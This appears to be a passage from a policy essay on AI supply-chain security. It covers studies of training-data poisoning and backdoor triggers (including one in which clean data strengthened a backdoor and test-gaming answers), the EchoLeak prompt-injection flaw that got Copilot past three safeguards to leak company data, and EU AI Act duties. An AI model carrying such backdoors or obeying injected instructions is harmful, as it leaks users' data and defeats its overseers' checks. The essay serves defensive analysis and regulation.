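Other evidence suggests that later training removes some of the effect of poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the gap fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model it fell less, from 18.6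 points to 7.4.

So larger models retained the poisoned behaviour better in one study and lost more of it in the other. The most likely reason is that the teams planted different kinds of behaviour. Instruction training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could remove a general preference but may never affect a rule that applies only when a particular trigger appears. This is a guess, and the teams' models and training recipes also differed.

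### Why checking a sample would miss them

In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. It adds that attackers struggle more to get chosen pages into a training set than to produce enough of them. The point about access is a good one, but the defender's advantage depends on whether inspection works, and the numbers suggest inspection will be difficult.

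The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If the ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set held some 155 million documents, and about one in 619,000 was poisoned.

If an inspector reads *n* documents at random and the poisoned share is *p*, the chance of reading at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column of the table is for the same 250 documents in 11 trillion tokens, which Carlini and colleagues cite as the right amount for a model of 500 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test models near that size, so 250 documents might not be enough to poison one.

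| Documents read | Chance of meeting one, 260 billion tokens | Chance of meeting one, 11 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | 3.7% |

The inspector would have to read about 1.85 million documents for a 95% chance with the smaller set. At a minute each, that would take about 15 years of full-time work, and the inspector would still need to recognise the poison. Unlike gibberish, the documents that Hu and colleagues planted are not easy to spot, because they read like routine technical notes.

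Software can read every document, so filtering the data is better than checking a sample. In the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 2,500, and the filter must then catch 96% to leave only 100. The developer never knows how many documents were planted. False alarms matter less, because a developer with 155 million documents can discard a few hundred thousand good ones. The main difficulty is finding a feature that the filter can detect when the poisoned documents are fluent prose.

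### Hashes and signatures

Hashes can completely prevent an attacker from poisoning an image dataset by buying lapsed domains that hosted its pictures, provided the maintainer publishes a hash of each picture and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had studied published hashes in the form they recommended. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

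Dataset publishers have to provide hashes and downloaders have to check them, but often they don't. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

Checking each image's hash also means discarding a lot of data that is probably harmless. Carlini and colleagues compared a dataset of 3.3 million images, first downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Some 2.9 million images were still online, but 1.8 million of those had changed. Most of the changes were probably innocent, since resizing a picture also changes its hash. A developer who enforced the check would still have to discard about 62% of the surviving images, which gives developers in a hurry a reason to leave the option off.

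Model files don't have this problem, because nobody has an innocent reason to alter one in transit. But an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature lets the software firm detect the swap even if the website hosting the file is compromised. The model company signs the file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

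A valid signature or matching hash does not show that a file was free of backdoors when it was signed or hashed. An attacker who steals the private key can also sign any file. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) mentions exposed keys as a risk and notes that there is no widely adopted standard for signing models, so many circulate without an integrity check. It also warns that updates often install automatically without review. Carefully verifying the original model gives a firm little protection if it then accepts every update unchecked.

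### Testing what arrives

By re-testing a downloaded model, the software firm could in principle prevent harm from any of these attacks, because it can refuse the model before a hospital uses it. But an altered model can still score normally, as Goh and colleagues warned, and so can a poisoned one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports similar results for models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that were poisoned during fine-tuning to misbehave on one chosen task. On other tasks, the planted behaviour appeared in 0.47% of answers on average.

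Specialised audits do better, but not well enough to rely on. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes one that tries to identify the task an attacker has poisoned. In three runs on 108 poisoned models, it identified the right task for 53 to 56. It did worst on the models with the fewest poisoned examples, finding about a third of those trained on ten such examples. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Such an audit is worth running because it sometimes catches a poisoned model and seldom flags a clean one. But a pass is weak evidence of safety, and it would be a mistake for a contract to treat it as proof.

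The firm also has to test the version it will run. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to use, and Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can look harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar can happen with data. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

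The team's explanation is that the model cannot tell whether the name or the task goes with the odd behaviour, because the two always occur together in the poisoned set. Clean examples of the same task without the name let the model tie the behaviour to the name. German is harmless, but the team got a similar effect with examples of a model gaming its tests. When the trigger was present, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%.

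The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. The data would probably be similar when a software firm adds a batch of clinical notes to those it already has. The supplier could train a model on the new batch alone, find nothing wrong and honestly call it clean. Only the firm can test the final mixture, so the duty to test it has to fall on the firm, whatever the supplier has promised.

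### Records that help afterwards

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and when the developer collected it. Suppose a researcher discovers that someone bought a lapsed domain in March and filled it with poisoned data. A developer with dated records can find everything it has downloaded from that domain since March, rather than having to suspect the whole dataset. It still has to remove the data's influence from its models, but it knows which ones may be affected.

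An AI bill of materials does the same job for a finished product by listing the models, datasets and software components that went into it. If a backdoor turns up in a popular base model, the hospital can check the list to see whether its assistant contains that model. Without a list, it has to ask the software firm, which may have to ask someone else.

Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge a bill of materials or alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data. A very detailed record can also expose secrets or reveal targets to an attacker. Signing the records helps against forgery. Exposure is harder to prevent, because the details that help a hospital trace a fault are often the same ones that help an attacker. A sensible compromise is for the supplier to publish a short list and keep the full one ready for investigators.

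After an attack, records also help only once someone notices it, which could take years with a backdoor. They can help prevent an attack only if someone uses them before training, for example to drop data from sites where anyone can post anonymously.

### The May 2025 guidance

The fullest official advice on all this is *AI Data Security* (2025). The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and cyber security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is not binding, unlike the EU AI Act, which also names data poisoning. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI systems, though others must do much of the work it describes.

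Dataset curators should attach hashes to their raw data, re-check it periodically, and certify as best they can that it was clean when published. Those who download the data should verify the hashes, discard whatever fails, and sign the dataset when they take it in. The agencies then want the data kept in a signed database that retains every earlier version, with each change signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and investigate. This last step stops an insider from quietly altering the data after everyone has approved it.

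The agencies suggest that a buyer, such as the hospital's software firm, ask the model company for a formal certificate that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. Because of the word "known", a company that never checked for poisoned data can honestly sign, while one that checked carefully and found some has more to explain. Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies make a better suggestion, that model companies show how they filter their data and provide test results. This would at least let a buyer compare two suppliers.

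The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that more than 20 times as much clean data did not help, and Clarke and colleagues have since shown that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Training on clean data after the poisoned data may still weaken the poison's effect, but that is a different measure. The agencies should withdraw or rewrite their advice.

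### Who can answer for the public web

These measures work best when somebody is in charge of the data. A curator can hash a dataset, and a hospital can vouch for its own notes. The agencies admit that pages collected from the open web by a crawler (a program that copies websites in bulk) have no trusted curator to notice bad edits and no original version to hash.

Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where anyone can add text to a page they don't own. Three parties each control one step between a comment and a training set. The site owner decides whether strangers can post. The crawler's operator, together with whoever extracts the text, determines whether comments come along with the article. The developer decides what to filter out. The team estimated the chance of getting through each step, using a large public crawl and the filters of one openly documented dataset:

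- 3.4% of pages had comment sections.
- 71.9% of the comments on those pages survived text extraction.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the developer's filters.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. But the comparison with the 250-document study overstates the attacker's chances. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in that study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with one comment each would probably have much less effect. The team also simulated the posting instead of doing it on live sites, where spam controls would have stopped some of it.

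It makes more sense to hold the makers of publishing software responsible than to hold millions of site owners responsible. Someone who runs a gardening blog gains nothing from protecting a language model and may not know that a crawler has visited. WordPress ran 85.2% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in the team's tests. Changing that default could do more than appealing to bloggers.

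Most of the responsibility still has to rest with the developer, who chose to use the data, makes money from it and is the only party able to examine the whole set. The agencies agree, and think an organisation that cannot afford to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. They suggest that those who do use it trust a captioned image, for example, only if it appears on many different sites. That makes an attack harder, but it also discards anything published in only one place, including much of what is worth reading on the web. Such a rule would do more harm in languages with little text online, where an attacker also needs less poisoned text to make up a large share of the data.

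A developer can reasonably be held responsible for stripping out comments, comparing old and new copies of a page, and keeping dated records, but it cannot guarantee that 155 million documents contain no poison. The agencies describe filtering at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor". Whoever runs the finished system must therefore provide some of the protection. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect than to rely on clean data.

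## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot: who answers for prompt injection

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could use prompt injection to steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to click on or answer. Checks along the supply chain would not have helped, because the attacker did not need to poison training data or alter a model file.

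### One email and three failed safeguards

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history, and adds whatever seems relevant to the prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how instructions in such an email could make Copilot include confidential details in its answer in a form that caused the employee's own software to send them to the attacker. Ravia leads the team that found the flaw, then called Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security. According to Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, everything in the model's prompt was at risk, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

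*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, describes three safeguards Microsoft had in place against attacks of this kind: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited where an answer could load content from. Aim's researchers got past all three. The classifier's task was perhaps the hardest, because the instructions could pass for a request to the human recipient, and such requests are common in office email.

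Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

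Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, describes it as "fully mitigated" and records no exploitation. A spokesperson told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft was in the best position to know, but it had an obvious interest in giving that answer. Customers would have struggled to check, because the attacker could keep Copilot from mentioning the email.

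Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for a repair. He put the delay down partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. But Microsoft had already dealt with a similar flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email could make the assistant collect data from the inbox. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, also after about five months. EchoLeak differed mainly in that the victim did not have to click a link, as the earlier attack required. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had already seen such attacks in a dozen products.

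### What each party could have done

Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A developer can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside a document or an email, and Gruss mentions active research on this. Such training might have made the attack less reliable, but OpenAI could not have known which part of a prompt came from a stranger unless Microsoft's application marked it.

Microsoft had far more options, because it decided what went into the prompt and what happened to the answer. Willison calls the combination that allows this kind of theft a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A builder can prevent the theft by removing any one of them. An office assistant without private data would be nearly useless, and one that ignored outside email would lose much of its value. Reddy and Gujral, who recommend keeping outside text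 apart from internal documents, accept that this removes some functionality. The ability to send data out was the easiest of the three to give up, since an assistant that summarises documents seldom needs to make the reader's browser contact an outside address.

Microsoft had already blocked the most obvious route for data to leave, since Copilot could not send email on its own, but the data left when Copilot displayed its answer. Likewise, removing the email function from the hospital's assistant would not protect patients' files if its answers could still load content from an outside website. The software firm has to look for every route by which data could leave, including routes that nobody would list as a permission.

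Customers could have reduced the loss by limiting what each employee's account could read, because Copilot searched only what the employee could open, but this would not have stopped the attack. The finders' accounts conflict on whether customers could have stopped it. Aim Labs mentions two settings, one that uses data-protection labels and one that makes Copilot ignore external email. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict the use of outside communications, so the second setting may have arrived with the repair, which could explain the conflict. Aim Labs thinks the default configuration probably left most organisations at risk, and a customer who had not heard of the flaw had little reason to change the defaults.

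The employee could have prevented this only by not using Copilot, because an ordinary question about work was enough to trigger the attack. Most security training teaches people to distrust links and attachments, which would not have helped here because the attack did not require a click.

### Microsoft's own division of duties

Cloud companies publish "shared-responsibility models", which list the security tasks the company performs and those it leaves to the customer. Microsoft's version for AI divides an AI product into a platform (the model and the computers that run it), an application built around the model, and usage, which covers people, accounts and data. In general, whoever performs a task is responsible for its security, so the division depends on what the customer buys. The table also draws on Microsoft's description of how it oversees its AI services and on a Microsoft e-book.

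| What the customer buys | Microsoft's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure for its own model | The infrastructure | The model, the application, the data and their use |
| A hosted model to build on | The platform, and a share of model design, tuning and integration | The application it builds and how people use it, plus the rest of the shared work |
| A finished product such as Copilot | The model, application, plugins and safety systems | Staff training, access rights and data security |

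This makes Microsoft responsible for EchoLeak, because all three failed safeguards belonged to a product for which it accepts "operational responsibility for the full application stack". A customer would not have to pursue OpenAI, because the table also lists managing the model as Microsoft's responsibility. Microsoft acted accordingly and repaired the flaw itself. Responsibility can differ for software that runs on the customer's devices. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, an advisory on a 2026 flaw in the iPhone app, required customers to act, presumably by installing an update.

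The usage layer fits EchoLeak less well. Microsoft wants more emphasis on "user behavior and accountability" because users have so much influence over what an AI system produces, but in EchoLeak the harmful influence came from a stranger, and the user behaved normally. Customers can more fairly be held responsible for access rights, since the flaw could have exposed more data at a company that let every employee open the payroll files. But Copilot is useful because it can search widely, and Microsoft does not say in its general division of tasks how much access is too much.

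The larger gap is that the table shows who had to repair Copilot but not who would have to cover losses. If a thief had used the flaw in March 2025, when Microsoft knew about it and its customers did not, compensation for the customer, or for the people named in its files, would have depended on contracts and law. Customers would not have known to switch Copilot off, because the public warning came only after the repair.

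The silence was justified because early publication would have helped attackers. ETSI's duty to tell operators about threats that a developer cannot resolve doesn't fit this case neatly, because Microsoft expected to resolve the flaw. Privately warning a few large customers and advising them to limit outside email might have been a reasonable compromise. A warning to all customers would have been hard to keep secret, since more than 10,000 businesses had connected Copilot to their work by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

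### A duty to limit the damage

Developers can train models to prioritise real instructions, and they can mark outside text as data or scan for attacks. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. David C of the NCSC regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on technology that doesn't make one, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

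The December 2025 article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. In EchoLeak, an attacker with no access to Copilot could trick it into using the employee's access to company files. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and therefore wants designers to assume that the trick will sometimes work.

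A designer who accepts this has to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger cannot open a company's internal files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open them either. Ordinary code should enforce the limit, because a second language model could also be fooled.

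The article also recommends logging what the model does, including failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

EchoLeak shows why a supplier that has leaked its customers' data should not be able to defend itself by pleading that the NCSC considers prompt injection insoluble. Nobody could have guaranteed that Copilot would ignore every injected instruction, but the theft also depended on an incomplete link filter and an overly permissive browser rule. Those are conventional faults in web software, and Microsoft could repair them. A supplier can reasonably refuse to promise that no injected instruction will ever work, but it should still answer for what such an instruction can reach. By the same reasoning, "fully mitigated" in Microsoft's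 advisory can only refer to this flaw, not to prompt injection in Copilot generally.

Gruss is more hopeful, and thinks a redesign could separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, either within models or in the applications around them. There is little disagreement about applications, as David C also cites work from Google and ETH Zurich on safer designs. It is still unclear whether a model can reliably learn the distinction. Meanwhile, buyers should be careful with products advertised as a solution. Aim Labs used its page about EchoLeak to promote its own "real-time guardrails", and David C advises buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection.

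Copilot has had further flaws since EchoLeak. Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) in May 2026. Information can leak for reasons unrelated to prompt injection, so the advisory's title is weak evidence about how well Copilot now resists it. Deliberately attacking such products measures their resistance more directly. *AgentRedBench* (2026) does this for AI agents connected to business software, a setting similar to EchoLeak's. Customers could ask suppliers for results from such tests. A good score would not guarantee security, because a real attacker can try wordings that the testers did not think of.

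The history of SQL injection suggests what to expect from prompt injection. Security specialists first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when a large share of websites already used databases. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are about to repeat this with AI. The people who build applications set the defaults, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone holds them to account.

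### Developers or deployers?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk, including attacks on the security of AI systems. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in AI security. Participants scored the responsibility of seven kinds of party from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

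Participants gave developers of general-purpose models the highest responsibility scores, with a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high for most of them. Deployers got a moderate to high share of responsibility for many risks, while users and the people affected by AI got a moderate share at most. One participant compared model developers to social media platforms, which are a better place to intervene than millions of individual accounts.

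The panel included few of the people who would have to carry these duties. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, and 12 worked for a government. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is more likely to buy general-purpose models than to build them, funded the study and reviewed its design. The bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

A more serious problem is that a single score combined three things: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for EchoLeak because the three answers differ. The study's categories add to the difficulty, since its "general-purpose developer" would be OpenAI, but its "deployer" is anyone who puts an AI system into a product for customers or uses one internally, which covers both Microsoft and the companies that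 bought Copilot. Taken literally, the panel's general verdict would put the main duty on OpenAI, which had much less control over the leak than Microsoft.

The argument for putting the duty on developers is stronger if "developer" includes whoever builds the application. Microsoft's one repair protected every customer. No customer could have made it, or even seen how Copilot chose the text for its prompts. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer working on safety uses its own time and may fall behind its rivals, while much of the benefit goes to other people. They doubt that voluntary action will be enough, so they think regulators must share the responsibility.

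The opposing argument is that a hospital knows its letters come from strangers and its files contain psychiatric notes, while a model company with thousands of customers cannot know this. The hospital also decides which records to connect, and it can refuse to buy the assistant. If it had no duty at all, it would have little reason to keep the assistant away from records it doesn't need. Reed and colleagues take roughly this view and would keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible.

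The main duty to prevent prompt injection should go to whoever assembles the application, because that party controls what enters the prompt, which tools the model can use and how data can leave. Dividing the duty equally among everyone involved would be worse. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and none acts on it. The model's developer should still train for resistance and tell builders how often it fails, and the customer should restrict access to its records. Microsoft assembles Copilot, so the main duty there is Microsoft's. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a hosted model takes on that duty itself, and may have to find and close the kind of gap that Microsoft took five months to repair.

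## The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act: legal security duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives the provider of an AI system the main duty to secure it. The provider is roughly whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which means Microsoft for Copilot and the software firm for the hospital's assistant. Unlike the British code and EN 304 223, the Act carries fines, but its security duty covers only "high-risk" systems and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices, covers many more products. Part of it has applied since September 2026.

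### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first route applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those for medical devices or lifts, if an outside body must assess the product. The second applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and policing. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a minor or preparatory task and does not profile people.

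In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and narrowed the product route to high-risk status. AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The hospital's assistant may therefore not be high-risk at all, since drafting discharge letters is mostly office work. If the software firm advertised it as an aid to diagnosis, it would probably be a medical device, and most medical software needs an outside assessment. The same product, with the same patient files and the same weakness to a hostile referral letter, could be high-risk or not depending on its stated purpose. Copilot is a general office assistant, so it would normally not be high-risk either, and the Act's security duty would not have covered EchoLeak. What follows assumes that the hospital's assistant is high-risk.

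### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph begins by requiring these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*).

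The referral letter fits this well, because a stranger wrote it and it changes what the assistant produces. Other cases fit less well. A clinician with a valid login who tricks the assistant into showing a neighbour's file is not obviously an unauthorised third party. A thief who copies the weights does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance, although the general duty of appropriate cybersecurity should still cover the theft.

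The next sentence requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The last one adds that these must include, "where appropriate", measures against five things:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Against poisoned clinical notes, for example, the software firm could check where the notes came from (prevent) and test the trained model for odd behaviour (detect). If it found a backdoor, it could withdraw the model (respond) and retrain from an earlier copy (resolve). Requiring a clinician to approve every change to a record would limit the damage from an undetected backdoor (control).

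The list does not name prompt injection. The closest item is inputs that cause the model to make a mistake, though a lawyer could argue that a model following a hidden instruction is doing what it was trained to do, and so has not made one. That argument should fail, because the opening duty covers any outsider who changes the system's outputs.

### What the provider and the deployer must each do

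The provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging, correct faults and report serious incidents. Before selling the system, it must also show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The provider does this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but an outside body usually assesses medical software.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with known circumstances that could weaken it. ETSI's standard only recommends giving the hospital this information. A software firm that knows its assistant sometimes obeys text in incoming letters would have to say so in the instructions.

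The hospital is the deployer, and Article 26 sets its duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how the system runs. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data suit the system's purpose. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

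Article 26 contains no separate cybersecurity duty and no duty to test for backdoors. That suits a small hospital better than the checklist by Goh and colleagues or ETSI's rule that operators test before deployment. But it gives the provider a lot of influence, because the provider's instructions determine much of what the deployer must do. If a software firm wrote "do not use with documents from outside the organisation", a hospital that used the product to summarise a referral letter would be in breach. A regulator should not accept such an instruction for a product whose main purpose is reading patient records, many of which come from elsewhere.

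Other laws still apply to the hospital. EU data protection law already requires it to secure patient records, whether or not it uses AI.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital can take on all the provider's duties without selling anything. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a "substantial modification" to such a system that leaves it high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

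A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the purpose the provider assessed. Suppose the hospital's IT staff give the assistant permission to send e-mail. This opens a route for patient files to leave the hospital, so it could well affect compliance with Article 15 even though the model is unchanged. The hospital would then be the provider of the changed system. If the software firm had assessed the e-mail function and offered it as an option, switching it on would not be a substantial modification. Hospitals should therefore ask which settings the assessment covered before they change any.

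The change of purpose is easier to make by accident. A hospital might buy the assistant as an office tool and then use it to rank emergency patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the list, so the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system that it didn't build and probably can't test.

The 2026 regulation then requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This requirement doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and providers will probably say so in their terms of sale. The hospital would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the original provider's help, which may be fair to the firm but would not benefit patients.

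### Written agreements with suppliers

The software firm cannot secure the assistant without information from the model company. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The amended text explicitly lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide. It also adds fines for breaching this duty or the duty to help a new provider.

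This requirement partly fills the gap that ETSI's standard leaves between one developer and another. A small software firm can now tell a large supplier that the law requires an agreement. But the Act doesn't specify what the agreement must contain beyond what is "necessary", and the firm may still have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The hospital is not a party to the agreement.

The duty does not apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who maintains a code library need not sign an agreement with every company that uses it, and would probably stop publishing if the law required one. The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so if the software firm builds on a language model whose weights anyone can download, it still needs a written agreement with the publisher, who may not know that the firm exists. The licence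 might serve as the agreement if it committed the publisher to providing the necessary information and help, but ordinary open-source licences do not.

### Turning "appropriate" into tests

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a standard for the attack clause of Article 15. The stated aim of their draft, *prEN 18282* (May 2026), is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough.

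The provider first records what the system is for, what needs protecting and where it runs. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks matter, and chooses measures. The draft has a section on each of the five problems in Article 15, mostly divided according to the five verbs that article uses. The provider then runs tests, including deliberate attacks, and documents the results.

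To test the hospital's assistant, the software firm might assume an attacker who can send letters but cannot see the assistant's standing instructions. The firm could give the assistant several hundred letters containing hidden instructions and count how often a summary changed or data left the system. An auditor could repeat the test, which would be more useful than arguing about what "appropriate" means.

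The provider will probably have to set and defend most of the numerical limits on how many failures are acceptable under each attack. The draft has a heading for acceptance criteria, but according to the contents list, that section shares a page with three other headings and the start of the next chapter, which leaves little room for such limits. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it allows a provider to use other measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies this in its documentation.

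The draft is more up to date than the Act. It defines prompt injection, whether typed by a user or hidden in a document. But its section on threats to generative models is just over a page long, about half the length of its section on data poisoning.

The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so a provider could follow it closely and still have the kind of ordinary web flaw that let data out in EchoLeak. It covers weight theft by attackers who extract a model's parameters through its answers, but leaves it to other standards to cover intruders who copy the files from a server.

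### Where the draft stands

The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

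The security draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the German enquiry closed on 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. The draft will become a harmonised standard only once the Commission cites the published version in the Official Journal.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition. They call this measure exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 takes this route, it could be published unchanged even if a reviewer found a serious gap in May 2026. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request to the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency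 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

DIN also charges at least €149.80 for the draft, whereas ETSI gives its standards away. The price is trivial for a company that develops AI models, but it keeps out patients' groups and curious researchers who might have useful comments.

### Checking a system that keeps changing

If the model company updates its model a month after the software firm's tests, the assistant may fail on letters it used to handle safely. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned for and documented at the start.

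ETSI's specification TS 104 008 describes a way to keep checking whether a system meets its requirements. The assessor breaks each requirement down into things that software can measure, collects the measurements from the system, and repeats the evaluation at intervals or after a change. The software firm could test every model update with its several hundred hostile letters and hold back any that did worse than the last version.

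A dated series of results would also help a regulator, because it is harder to misrepresent than a single report. Automated checks would still miss attacks that use new wording, so the firm would also need people to attack the system by hand occasionally. The AI Act does not require anyone to use the ETSI specification.

### The delay, and what applies today

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed them. The main reasons it gives are delays to the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. According to the regulation, applying the rules anyway would have added costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date.

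In November 2025, the Commission had proposed making the start date depend on the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. That was better for security, because a company that disliked the rules would otherwise have gained from every delay in writing the standards. The drawback is that the rules may start before prEN 18282 is ready to use.

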